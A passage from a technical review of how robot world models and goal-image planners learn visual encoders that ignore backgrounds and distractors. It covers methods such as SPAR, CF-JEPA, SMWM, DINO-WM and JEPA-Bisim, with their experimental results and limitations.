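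The comparison may understate what augmentation can do. Han and colleagues applied the cropping while training the VAE. If the decoder had to reconstruct the cropped image, the encoder had to record the crop's position instead of learning to ignore it. Han and colleagues also didn't report a test with overlays, which would have altered the background.

The two bisimulation methods did worst on every task, even though they learned from the true distance to the goal rather than a latent distance. Bisimulation depends on the reward, and each goal defines a different reward. Han and colleagues suggest that these methods would in effect need a separate encoder for every goal, whereas a perfectly aligned encoder serves all goals.

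They also measured the latent distance between matched states directly, with what they call the latent error rate:

Err = E [ ‖e(x_i) − e(x_0)‖ / ‖e(x_i)‖ ]

where x_i and x_0 show the same state in room i and in a reference room. With the matching loss, the error was almost zero in the training rooms. Without it, the error was large even though the agents performed well there. In unseen rooms, the matching loss reduced the error significantly but not to zero. On the door task, the spreading loss reduced it further, and variants with a lower latent error also did better at the task. When Han and colleagues matched images from ordinary practice instead of replayed sequences, the encoder mixed up different states and the agent failed to learn well even in the training rooms.

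The error rate tests only one of the two conditions for perfect alignment, since an encoder that gave every image the same latent could also score zero. Han and colleagues checked for this by giving the decoder a latent from one room and the number of another room. The decoder redrew almost the same arm and object positions in the second room. The error rate also divides by the length of the latent, not by the distance between the latents of different states, so it doesn't show whether the remaining background gap is smaller than, say, the effect of moving the puck by a centimetre.

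The method requires the designer to reproduce the same states under different appearances. In a simulator, this takes a reset and a change of texture. With a real arm, someone would have to return the puck to the same spot, redecorate the room and repeat the actions, and a slight difference in the first contact could send the puck somewhere else. The training rooms must also be static, because a room number doesn't specify which frame of a video the decoder should draw. During training, each goal image comes from the room where the agent is practising, so the results don't separately measure the effect of using a goal image from a different room.

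### Aligning the start and the goal

*Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Soltani and Agostinelli, 2026) addresses mismatched goal images. In its example, the goal photograph was taken in a bright room, but the room is now dark. Unless the agent can switch on the lights, no sequence of actions can reproduce the photograph.

Their method, SPAR, first trains an encoder and a world model on clean images only. Each latent is a list of zeros and ones. SPAR then freezes both networks, alters the clean images and trains a separate alignment network A to recover the original latents:

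L = ‖A(s̄) − e(s)‖²

where s̄ is the altered version of s. At test time, SPAR passes both the start image and the goal image through A and rounds every entry to 0 or 1. Any error below 0.5 disappears completely, so the planner can start from exactly the latent that a clean image would have given.

Soltani and Agostinelli tested SPAR on altered images of a Rubik's Cube and of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The alterations included changes in lighting, background, blur and camera position. Without the alignment network, the same planner solved every unaltered puzzle but none of the altered ones. With the network, it solved 89.9% of 16,000 altered cubes and 96.3% of 18,000 altered Sokoban puzzles.

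The alignment network had trained on the same kinds of alteration. To test a new kind, the researchers photographed a real cube with a phone, and SPAR solved five of ten cases. With only ten cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

They also trained a world model directly on the altered images. It predicted the next latent with only about 50% accuracy, partly because the alteration changed from one step to the next and made a predictable puzzle look random. This supports learning the world model from clean images and correcting the input separately, at least when clean images are available.

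SPAR's planner estimates the remaining number of moves with a learned function instead of a Euclidean latent distance, and it recognises the goal only when every bit matches. A conference poster by Soltani and Agostinelli includes a failure in which 99.5% of the bits were correct. A Euclidean distance would tolerate such an error better, but most of the goal-image systems described so far use latents with continuous entries, where rounding can't remove small errors.

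### Goal images from another world

A designer can also use paired data to train the policy, rather than the encoder, to cope with a mismatched goal. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) did this in Minecraft. They recorded 1,160 demonstrations, each in a different game world, of people finding an object and then mining it, hunting it or placing a block on it. During training, they paired each demonstration with a goal image of the same type of object from another world, with a mask marking the object. The terrain in the goal image therefore didn't help the policy find its target.

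ROCKET-2 is an earlier policy than Attacca, and its training goals come from the same world as the demonstration. For a comparison, both policies started from the same weights and trained on the new demonstrations. When tested on four goal images with different backgrounds, Attacca succeeded in 68% to 96% of episodes and ROCKET-2 in 8% to 28%.

A second test helps explain the difference. ROCKET-2 succeeded in 75% of episodes when the goal image showed the target from close by in the same world, 24% when it showed the target from far away in the same world, and 30% when it came from a different world. Attacca's rates were 89%, 89% and 81%, respectively. In one episode with a distant goal view, ROCKET-2 found the diamond ore and approached it, then backed away until its view resembled the goal image.

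An agent with a latent-distance reward could easily behave in the same way, because that reward measures how closely the agent's view matches the goal view. If the photographer stood far from the target, the agent also gets its highest reward far from it. The experiment therefore illustrates a risk of image matching, but it doesn't measure latent distance. Attacca imitates human actions, and its image encoder is a frozen DINO model. So any tolerance to the background must come from the layers after the encoder, and the DINO latents of two worlds may be as far apart as before.

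The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of goal images, because Attacca has two further training signals, one for locating the target in the current view and one for distinguishing searching, approaching and interacting. The mask gives both policies information that an ordinary goal photograph lacks. The paired images also show the same type of object in different states. An encoder trained to give such pairs the same latent would discard the object's position, which a goal image for a pushing task has to specify.

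### When an alteration removes task information

The main objection to all these methods is that the designer may teach the encoder to ignore something that matters. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, where rotating the image may change which action is correct. Soltani and Agostinelli treat a change as irrelevant if it doesn't alter the number of moves remaining. Changing the background behind a Rubik's Cube meets this test, but drastically changing the colours of its stickers does not.

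Han and colleagues tried four of RAD's image alterations with Skew-Fit, and cropping worked best. They note that covering a random patch with a single colour can hide the end of the robot's arm, and that changing the colours of the whole image also changes the puck's colour.

For a goal-image agent, the condition Hansen and colleagues use must hold for every goal a user might choose. For example, a goal photograph might show a red block on the left and a blue one on the right. If training has shifted all colours at random, the encoder can still learn that the blocks differ, but not which one was red. It may then give the swapped arrangement almost the same latent, so the agent receives nearly the maximum reward for the wrong result. Even cropping carries some risk. If the picture shows only a puck on a plain table, shifting the image by four pixels, or about 5% of its width, looks the same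 as moving the puck that far. If the table's edge is also visible, the encoder can still use the puck's position relative to it.

Overlays make colour differences harder to detect but seldom remove them. For example, if a bright puck has a red-channel value of 0.9 and a dark one has 0.2, blending with α = 0.5 gives the first a value between 0.45 and 0.95 and the second a value between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the photograph. Only values from 0.45 to 0.6 could come from either puck, and the surrounding pixels may help to tell them apart.

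The choice of training target also affects what happens when an alteration is too strong. In SODA, the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the same encoder, so a distinction the encoder can't recover from altered images may gradually fade from the target. In SPAR, the target comes from a frozen encoder trained only on clean images. An alteration that hides a sticker makes the alignment network predict the wrong latent, but the latent space still distinguishes the two cubes, and a clearer photograph can produce the right latent.

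Recording real images in different surroundings avoids artificial damage to the picture, but the designer still has to decide what is relevant. Some of the training rooms in PA-SkewFit also differed in the look of the objects. An encoder that aligned those rooms perfectly would ignore an object's colour or texture along with the wallpaper, so it would not work for goals that depend on that colour or texture.

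## Encoders trained to keep what the agent controls

A designer who trains an encoder on altered images has to decide in advance what it should ignore. A robot's log may make that unnecessary, because it records the action taken between each pair of consecutive images. Those actions move the robot's arm but not the wallpaper or the people walking past. Training the encoder so that the action can be predicted from the images' latents therefore favours information about the arm, and it needs no reward, decoder or list of distractors.

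### The inverse dynamics loss

An inverse dynamics objective adds a small network h, which receives the latents of two successive images and estimates the action a_t between them. For actions with continuous values, training minimises

L_inv = E ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

and adjusts the encoder along with h. In the moving-dot experiment, a loss of this kind kept track of the controlled dot even when the noise behind it stood still.

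The exogenous block MDP from the first section helps to explain why. Two successive images determine the controllable parts k and k′ and the backgrounds ξ and ξ′. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was a is proportional to

π(a | k) · T(k′ | k, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

where π is the probability that whoever collected the data chose a. The last factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Knowing the background therefore doesn't improve the estimate. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, prove this for images any number of steps apart, provided that the choice of action does not depend on the background. If an operator slows the arm whenever the lights dim, π depends on ξ, and an encoder that records the lights can recover the action better.

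The loss also works against collapse. If every image has the same latent, h can do no better than output the average action. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove a more specific result. Suppose two actions a₁ and a₂, taken from the same state with probabilities p and 1 − p, lead to visibly different images, but the encoder gives both images the same latent. The inverse error, averaged over the d numbers that make up an action, is then at least

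p(1 − p) · ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / d

If pushes of −1 and +1 along one axis are equally common, this equals 1. A JEPA's prediction error on the same two transitions can be zero, because the encoder maps both outcomes to the same easily predicted latent.

However, the inverse loss doesn't force the encoder to discard the background. As Lamb and colleagues point out, an encoder that copies the image also allows perfect recovery of the action. The loss also doesn't require the encoder to record everything the agent controls. If the action is a movement of the robot's hand, the hand's position before and after is enough to identify it, so the encoder can leave out the puck.

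### Predicting actions over several steps

A one-step loss can also let an encoder give the same latent to states that are far apart. Suppose an agent moves around a circular track with twelve numbered positions, and at each step goes forward one position, goes back one or stays. An encoder that keeps only the position's remainder after division by three still lets h recover every action. But positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 then share a latent, so the latent distance to a goal at position 7 is zero from all four.

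A two-step version estimates the first action from the current latent and the latent two steps later. From position 2, the agent can reach position 1 in two steps by going back once and staying once, but it can reach position 4 only by going forward twice. An encoder that maps positions 1 and 4 to the same latent removes this difference, so its loss is higher.

Lamb and colleagues observed this merging with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys in view. The one-step model gave the same latent to the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, as their theory predicted. Their multistep method, AC-State, distinguished all nine positions.

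Efroni and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a multistep method in this setting. Their algorithm works outwards from a nearly fixed starting state:

1. Take the action sequences kept so far, one for each controllable state reached, and extend each by every possible action.
2. Run the extended sequences in random order and train a classifier to identify the sequence from the final image.
3. If the classifier gives two sequences nearly the same probability across the images, treat them as leading to the same state and drop one.

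The ducks on the pond move the same way whichever action sequence the agent runs, so they don't help the classifier. The number of episodes needed grows with S²A²H, apart from a logarithmic factor, where S is the number of controllable states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The number of possible backgrounds does not enter the bound directly. After 200,000 episodes per time step in a grid world with five drifting ellipses drawn over the image, the algorithm no longer merged sequences that led to different states.

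The guarantee assumes a finite number of controllable states, nearly deterministic effects of actions, and a classifier flexible enough to represent the ideal answer. The agent must also follow fixed action sequences without reacting to what it sees. AC-State drops the fixed starting state. It minimises

L = −log P(a_t | e(s_t), e(s_{t+j}); j)

for a randomly chosen number of steps j and, among the encoders with the lowest loss, selects the one with the fewest distinct latents. This last condition is what removes the background. The proof still requires finitely many states and deterministic transitions, which, as Lamb and colleagues acknowledge, rules out continuous control.

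*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies two gaps in that proof. Lamb and colleagues had assumed that j need not exceed m, the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The paper gives a four-state example with m = 3 that needs j = 4, and shows that the required j can grow roughly with the square of m. The second gap is that no value of j may be enough if the agent can visit each state only at regular intervals, such as every second step. The paper fixes both problems by allowing a larger j and adding a loss for predicting the next latent, which separates states with different futures.

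Even the repaired guarantee covers only which images share a latent, not how far apart different latents are, which is what a latent-distance reward measures. AC-State avoids this problem by building a graph of its latents and searching it for the shortest path. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) brings multistep inverse training into a goal-image planner, where the inverse network also provides an initial action sequence for the cross-entropy method to improve. The system beat earlier latent planners on four control benchmarks.

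### Sensorimotor World Models

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use the simpler one-step loss in a latent planner. Their model, SMWM, keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and much the same predictor but replaces SIGReg with inverse dynamics:

L = L_fwd + λ · L_inv

L_fwd is the JEPA's prediction error, which already discourages the encoder from recording random motion. Recording it doesn't reduce L_inv either. In a test with one controlled dot and one random dot, almost all the variance of the 64-entry latent lay in two directions, the number needed to represent the controlled dot's position. This argument doesn't cover a fixed background, which adds nothing to either term.

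In another test, a triangle moved and rotated at random. When the recorded action included both the movement and the rotation, a decoder trained afterwards on the frozen latents reproduced the triangle sharply. When the action included only the movement, the decoder produced a round blur in the right place, because the latent had lost the orientation.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested planning on four tasks that LeWorldModel also uses. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must match the pose in the goal image. In PushT, a dot pushes a T-shaped block. In Cube, a robot gripper moves a cube, and in TwoRoom, a dot passes through a doorway. On clean images, SMWM roughly matched their own run of LeWorldModel on three tasks and beat it on Cube, 84% to 59%.

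On PushT, however, a linear probe explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation from SMWM's latent, compared with 93% from LeWorldModel's. This fits the concern that the pusher's own movement reveals most of the action. The weight λ also needed tuning for each environment, from 0.1 on TwoRoom to 30 on PushT. The value that worked best on TwoRoom reduced performance on Reacher to nearly random.

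### CF-JEPA and its divided latent

SMWM plans with the whole latent, including any background it retains. Byrd and colleagues instead give the background its own place. CF-JEPA, published in October 2026, divides LeWorldModel's 192-entry latent into a controllable part zᶜ with 128 entries and an uncontrollable part zᵘ with 64. Four losses shape the two parts:

- The forward loss uses two predictors. One predicts the next zᶜ from the current zᶜ and the action, and the other predicts the next zᵘ from the current zᵘ alone.
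- The inverse loss trains a network to recover the action from two successive values of zᶜ.
- The adversarial loss trains another network to recover the action from two successive values of zᵘ. Its gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make this network fail.
- SIGReg, as in LeWorldModel, keeps the latents spread out.

The full objective is

L = L_fwd + α · L_inv + β · L_adv + γ · L_SIGReg

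with β = 1, γ = 0.09 and α set to 3 or 10 depending on the task. The planner ignores zᵘ and measures the distance to the goal in zᶜ alone.

The adversarial loss removes information about the action from zᵘ, but no loss directly removes the background from zᶜ. SIGReg gives some indirect help because it favours independent entries, which discourages the encoder from recording the same background twice. If the background is too complex for 64 entries, the rest may still end up in zᶜ.

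### Results with moving rectangles

Byrd and colleagues trained every model in the distractor tests on images that contained the coloured rectangles described in the first section. The table gives success rates on clean images and on images with two rectangles.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, two | SMWM, clean | SMWM, two | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
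| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| PushT | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The clean scores for LeWorldModel and SMWM come from those models' own papers, and such scores vary between laboratories. LeWorldModel's paper reports 0.74 on Cube, but Ivashkov and colleagues got 0.59 when they ran the model. This variation is much too small to explain a fall from 0.96 to 0.01. With two rectangles, the inverse loss alone was enough on three tasks, and dividing the latent made a clear difference only on Reacher. Byrd and colleagues suggest that Reacher's thin arm covers so little of the image that the model has little to learn from.

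On clean images, CF-JEPA did worse than LeWorldModel on Reacher (0.61 against 0.86) and PushT (0.78 against 0.96). On PushT it did better with rectangles than without, probably because SIGReg forces both parts of the latent to encode something. A clean PushT scene contains nothing uncontrollable, so information about the block may go into zᵘ, which the planner ignores. Probe results support this explanation: the block's position and angle could be recovered more accurately from zᶜ after training with rectangles. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 on clean images.

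Byrd and colleagues then added more rectangles for SMWM and CF-JEPA.

| Task | Rectangles | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 16 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| PushT | 32 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| PushT | 64 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Cube | 32 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Cube | 64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Cube | 128 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| TwoRoom | 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| TwoRoom | 16 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

SMWM did better on PushT with 32 rectangles than with 16 because its results varied widely between training runs. With 16, the standard deviation was as large as the mean. Some SMWM runs collapsed and others only got worse, whereas CF-JEPA never collapsed. The Cube rows are weak evidence about perception, because success on that task barely depends on the current image.

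Byrd and colleagues used ManiSkill, a robot simulator, to test a task that does depend on it. The arm already holds a cube and must carry it to a goal position. The planner controls the joints directly, so it has to infer the arm's pose from the image. The table shows success rates at different tolerances with 16 rectangles.

| Allowed distance from goal | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
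| 6 cm | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 cm | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 4 cm | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 cm | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2 cm | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

CF-JEPA's advantage over SMWM is larger at the tighter tolerances. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because each model has only three training runs and CF-JEPA's standard deviations are 0.12 to 0.17 at 3 cm and below. Byrd and colleagues report no scores for this task without the rectangles, so it's also unclear how much of the failure at 2 cm the rectangles cause.

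### A measure of collapse

To measure collapse on Reacher, Byrd and colleagues used the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²

Here v_i is the variance of the latents along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 50 if it is spread equally over 50 directions. With two rectangles, the ratio fell from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWorldModel, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM, and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA.

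SMWM's clean value of 3.7 doesn't indicate collapse. Four directions are enough to represent the arm's two joint angles, each as a point on a circle, and Ivashkov and colleagues found about four in SMWM's latent. A high ratio doesn't prove that an encoder is good, since a latent containing only 50 independent background values of equal variance would have a ratio of 50.

Byrd and colleagues therefore trained decoders on the frozen latents. The decoders reconstructed the arm from CF-JEPA's zᶜ but produced only a blur from zᵘ, and the arm was missing entirely from the other two models' reconstructions. This shows that zᶜ encodes the arm. But the test images had no rectangles, so the check doesn't show how far zᶜ moves when only the rectangles change, which is what matters for the distance to a goal.

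The tests cover only one family of distractors, which was also present in training. Distractors hid parts of the task only in extra runs on Cube, which provide little evidence about perception. The tests also needed a separate inverse-loss weight for each task. Byrd and colleagues name richer scenes and a real robot as the next step.

### Backgrounds that stay still

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested fixed distractors by redrawing recorded episodes of the same tasks, each in one of several combinations of colours and background, without changing the movements. They then trained LeWorldModel with and without an inverse dynamics loss, keeping SIGReg in both cases. The goal image always had the same colours and background as the current image.

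| Task | Appearances | Success without inverse loss | Success with inverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 1 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| PushT | 24 | 9.1% | 77.2% |
| TwoRoom | 1 | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| TwoRoom | 36 | 53.2% | 97.3% |
| Cube | 1 | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Cube | 24 | 60.7% | 75.4% |

Reacher stayed at 100% throughout. With a single appearance, the inverse loss raised scores or left them unchanged, although Byrd and colleagues suspect that it lowers CF-JEPA's scores on clean images. Those lower scores may instead come from dividing the latent or, in SMWM's case, from removing SIGReg.

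To check that the gain on PushT came from the encoder, Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained the inverse network without letting it change the encoder, and success fell to 21.1%. When they shuffled the actions so that the actions no longer matched the images, success fell to 9.4%.

However, the encoder kept the background as well as the block, and the appearance could still be decoded from the latent. On appearances absent from training, success was only 13.4%, compared with 4.2% without the inverse loss. This fits the earlier argument that the inverse loss preserves what reveals the action but neither rewards nor penalizes keeping anything else. The current and goal images also had matching appearances, so the test doesn't cover a goal photograph from another room.

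The shuffling test also shows that the method depends on correct action records, which most video lacks. Without them, a model has to infer the actions from the video, and it can treat background motion as an action. In *Segment to Focus*'s tests on the Distracting Control Suite, policies built on such a model earned 8% of an expert's return. Adding 128,000 true action labels raised this to 57%. The masked reconstruction loss described earlier raised it from 8% to 36% without labels, but it requires someone to point out the agent to a segmentation tool.

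### What matters but does not respond

An encoder that keeps only what the agent controls will drop some things the task needs. Suppose a goal photograph shows the gripper directly above a part on a conveyor belt. If the latent omits the part, the distance is smallest when the gripper returns to its photographed position, wherever the part is. The triangle that lost its orientation shows that such an omission can happen. Freed and colleagues suspected that a similar omission explained many methods' low scores on their version of Reacher, which has a separate target. CF-JEPA's tests could not reveal this fault because its Reacher goal is a pose of the arm itself.

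These encoders can also keep some things the agent doesn't control. An obstacle that blocks the arm changes what each action does, so information about it can help recover the action, and Lamb and colleagues count it as part of the state the encoder should keep. A target or signal light that never affects the arm's motion doesn't help in this way, so the encoder may discard it. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their training may discard information that later tasks need, and call this a feature rather than a bug.

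*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping information about what the agent controls and what it doesn't in separate parts of the latent. The researchers combined four recordings of the agent in a grid world with four of a wandering ball and rendered all 16 combinations. In LeWorldModel's latent, the ball's path accounted for 38% as much variation as the agent's. Their system, FactorWorld, trains one part of the latent to stay the same when only the ball's path changes and another to stay the same when only the agent's does.

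Shi, Guo and colleagues then compared planning with different parts of the latent. Their own planner, which reads the agent's pose, the goal and the walls from the latent, had a success rate of 76.8% using the scene and the agent, and 78.9% when they added the ball. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so this is weak support for keeping uncontrolled objects. A cross-entropy planner did no better with the agent part alone, succeeding in 12.7% of episodes, compared with 13.6% for the full latent. They conclude that a latent can be stable under outside motion without its distances reflecting progress towards the goal.

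### What responds but does not matter

An encoder can also have the opposite fault and keep things that the agent can change but the user doesn't care about. The inverse loss favours them because they help to predict the action. None of the experiments above isolates this case, so the argument below is inferred from how the distance works.

If the arm's pose differs from the goal photograph by 3 and the block's position by 1, in separate entries of the latent, the squared distance is 10. Copying the photographed pose without touching the block reduces it to 1, while pushing the block into place and leaving the arm 3 units away reduces it only to 9. An agent that can turn its camera has a similar shortcut. Turning the camera changes almost the whole image, so an inverse loss strongly encourages the encoder to record the viewing angle. If the goal photograph was taken from another angle, the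 agent can shrink the distance by looking in that direction. The closest evidence comes from Bui and colleagues, whose planner did somewhat better when they left fast-changing features, such as the arm's pose, out of the distance.

A shadow can move the goal itself. Let p be the arm's position, with the goal at p = 0. When someone took the photograph, the lamp was overhead and the shadow also fell at 0. The lamp has since moved, and the shadow now falls at p + 2. If the latent records both positions, the squared distance is

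p² + (p + 2)²

This is 4 at the true goal but only 2 at p = −1, so the agent stops one unit away from the goal. CF-JEPA's split between zᶜ and zᵘ would not prevent this error. The shadow moves with the arm and so reveals the action, so the adversarial loss pushes it out of zᵘ and into zᶜ, which the planner uses.

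## Whether large pretrained vision models already solve the problem

Most of the encoders described so far learned from images from one robot or simulator, which show only a few backgrounds. Large pretrained vision models learn from huge collections of ordinary photographs, which show objects against many different backgrounds. If such a model's features already separate an object from its background, a designer could use the frozen model as the encoder and get stable latent distances without a list of distractors or a special loss.

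Freezing the encoder also prevents collapse during training, and it keeps training from making the encoder record the wallpaper instead of the puck, as a JEPA's loss can when the background is still. But training can't remove background information from a frozen encoder either, so any that it records affects the distance.

### A planner built on frozen features

In *DINO-WM* (2024), Zhou, Pan and colleagues built a latent planner on DINOv2, a vision model trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They argue that perception is a general task that a model can learn from internet images, and that a world model can't always learn it from scratch in a new environment.

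DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of square patches and outputs a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. It also outputs one token for the whole image. DINO-WM uses the patch tokens. In a typical setup there are 196 of them with 384 numbers each, so the latent has about 75,000 entries, compared with 192 in LeWorldModel. The system works as follows:

1. The frozen DINOv2 encodes the last few camera images.
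2. A small network encodes the action and attaches the result to every patch token.
3. A second transformer learns to predict all the patch tokens of the next image, with squared error as its loss.
4. At test time, the cross-entropy method searches for actions whose predicted final tokens have the smallest squared distance to the goal image's tokens.

Zhou and colleagues compared several frozen encoders in the same planner. The tasks were to steer a ball through a maze (PointMaze), push a T-shaped block into a given pose (PushT) and pass through a doorway (Wall). The table gives success rates over 50 start-goal pairs.

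| Frozen encoder | PointMaze | PushT | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained on labelled photographs | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| R3M, pretrained for robotics | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DINO, whole-image token | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| DINOv2, patch tokens | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The first three encoders reduce the image to a single list of numbers, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this loses the spatial detail needed for precise manipulation. DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials with walls and doors in new places, but in only 34% with block shapes that were not in the training data. These changes affect what the agent has to do, so the trials do not test resistance to distractors.

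Patch tokens preserve detail, but a large background can also contribute much of the distance between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small puck moves from one patch to another and changes both tokens by a squared distance of 1, while a new wall colour changes each of the other 194 tokens by 0.02. The puck contributes 2 to the total and the wall 3.88, so the distance depends mostly on the wall even though the wall's effect on each token is 50 times smaller. If the goal photograph shows the same wall, the wall's contribution largely cancels.

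### The whole-image token and the patch tokens

Hiremath (2026), in *GIRL*, makes the most explicit claim that DINOv2 ignores backgrounds. GIRL is a reinforcement learning system built on DreamerV3's world model, and it uses DINOv2's whole-image token to keep the model's predictions realistic. According to Hiremath, this token changes little when only the background changes but responds sharply to the agent's posture:

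‖e(s) − e(s′)‖ ≪ ‖e(s_t) − e(s_{t+k})‖

Here e is DINOv2, s and s′ are images that differ only in their background, and s_{t+k} is the image a moderate number of steps after s_t. If this held for the images a robot sees, using a goal photograph taken in another room would do little harm.

Hiremath calls the inequality empirical and refers to an ablation for the numbers, but the ablation compares task scores, not distances. It used a simulated cheetah, humanoid and dog, with a new frame from a natural video as the background in each episode. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the human or expert reference gets 1. GIRL scored 0.76 and DreamerV3 scored 0.54. Replacing DINOv2 with an equally large VAE encoder trained on the task reduced GIRL's score to 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 it reached with a constant in place of the token, though the confidence intervals overlap.

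These results suggest that DINOv2's pretraining helped, not just its size. They are weaker evidence about whether distances between DINOv2 features resist distractors, because the rewards came from the simulator and a learned projection between the token and the world model could have filtered out some of the background. The paper's numbers also need caution, because the gap between DINOv2 and the VAE encoder is 0.19 in the text but 0.13 when calculated from the table, and a reduction reported elsewhere is given as "0.00" in place of a real figure.

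Toso and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the patch tokens. They computed the first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most, for a PointMaze image. In DINOv2 and two similar models, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, this component mostly encoded the background and the maze's layout. They cite the DINOv2 paper for the observation that the background tends to dominate the first component.

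That plot alone does not contradict Hiremath. A model that separates objects from background should have a component that distinguishes their patches within a single image. The plot doesn't show how far the features move when someone repaints the wall.

A second, more relevant plot from Toso and colleagues covers three states of the maze, each drawn in front of three backgrounds. It shows the first two principal components of the latents of the nine resulting images. Images of the same state lay far apart along the first component when their backgrounds differed. In this small version of the direct test from the second section, the background moved the latent more than the state did. With only nine images, however, the result depends heavily on how different the chosen backgrounds and states were.

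The kind of token could explain the disagreement. A whole-image token can summarise the main object and omit much of its surroundings, whereas the patch tokens describe every part of the wall. But Hiremath's animals also cover much more of the image than a small ball in a maze, so a change of posture affects the features more. GIRL also uses a larger version of DINOv2 on much smaller images, with about 20 patches instead of 196.

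To settle the question, an experimenter would have to compute both kinds of token for the same images and compare

R = (average distance when only the background changes) / (average distance when only the state changes)

Neither Hiremath nor Toso and colleagues report this comparison. If R were much lower for the whole-image token, a designer would still have to weigh that against the token's success rate of 0.44 on PushT. A high R for the patch tokens wouldn't prove that planning fails, because, as the first section showed, a constant background gap in separate entries of the latent adds the same amount to every plan's squared distance.

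### A learned filter on top of DINOv2

JEPA-Bisim, the method of Toso and colleagues, keeps DINOv2 frozen and adds a small trainable network that compresses each patch token from 384 numbers to 32. The planner then predicts and compares only these compressed latents, written w. Training is meant to make their distances follow a bisimulation metric, a graded version of the grouping used by VIBES:

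d(z, z′) = |r − r′| + γ · W₁(P, P′)

Here r and r′ are the expected rewards in the two states, P and P′ are the distributions of their next states, and γ is a factor below one. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn P into P′.

A planner with many goals has no single reward, so Toso and colleagues drop the first term. This leaves d = γ · W₁, whose only bounded solution is a distance of zero between all states. If D is the largest distance between any two states, W₁ can't exceed D, so D can't exceed γD. Since γ is below one, D must be zero.

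The training losses have the same weakness. With F for the predictor, they are

L_dyn = E ‖F(w_t, a_t) − w_{t+1}‖²

L_bisim = E ( ‖w − w′‖ − γ‖F(w, a) − F(w′, a′)‖ )²

where w and w′ come from different recorded moments, with actions a and a′. Both losses are zero if the compressed latents collapse, so Toso and colleagues add a guard.

The bisimulation loss doesn't specifically target backgrounds either. If two episodes differ by an amount δ that never changes, the loss compares δ with γδ and so favours shrinking the difference. This applies to the colour of the wall and to the position of a block that nobody has pushed yet.

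The guard therefore largely determines what information the encoder keeps. Training starts with VICReg's variance and covariance terms. In the example run, Toso and colleagues identified the principal components after 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and then stopped requiring the first one to vary while still requiring the rest to. This allows the largest source of variation to shrink, on the assumption that it is the background. If a robot arm filled most of the image, the largest source might be the arm. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for every encoder or environment, and treat the modified guard as optional where it doesn't.

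They also prove that the difference in planning cost between two states is at most proportional to d. If an encoder reproduced the reward-free metric perfectly, all states would have the same latent and the same cost, so this bound would be true but useless. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its experiments.

### Planning in front of new backgrounds

Toso and colleagues trained the planners on the usual scenes and introduced new backgrounds only at test time. The exception was a version of DINO-WM trained with domain randomisation, in which 40% of the training data had altered colours or gradients behind the maze. Each condition had 50 episodes. The success rates in the table are calculated from the relative losses of success that the paper reports.

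| Test scene | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, DINO-WM with randomisation | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Slight change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Colour gradient | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Large colour change | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Large colour gradient | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
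| Moving dots | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

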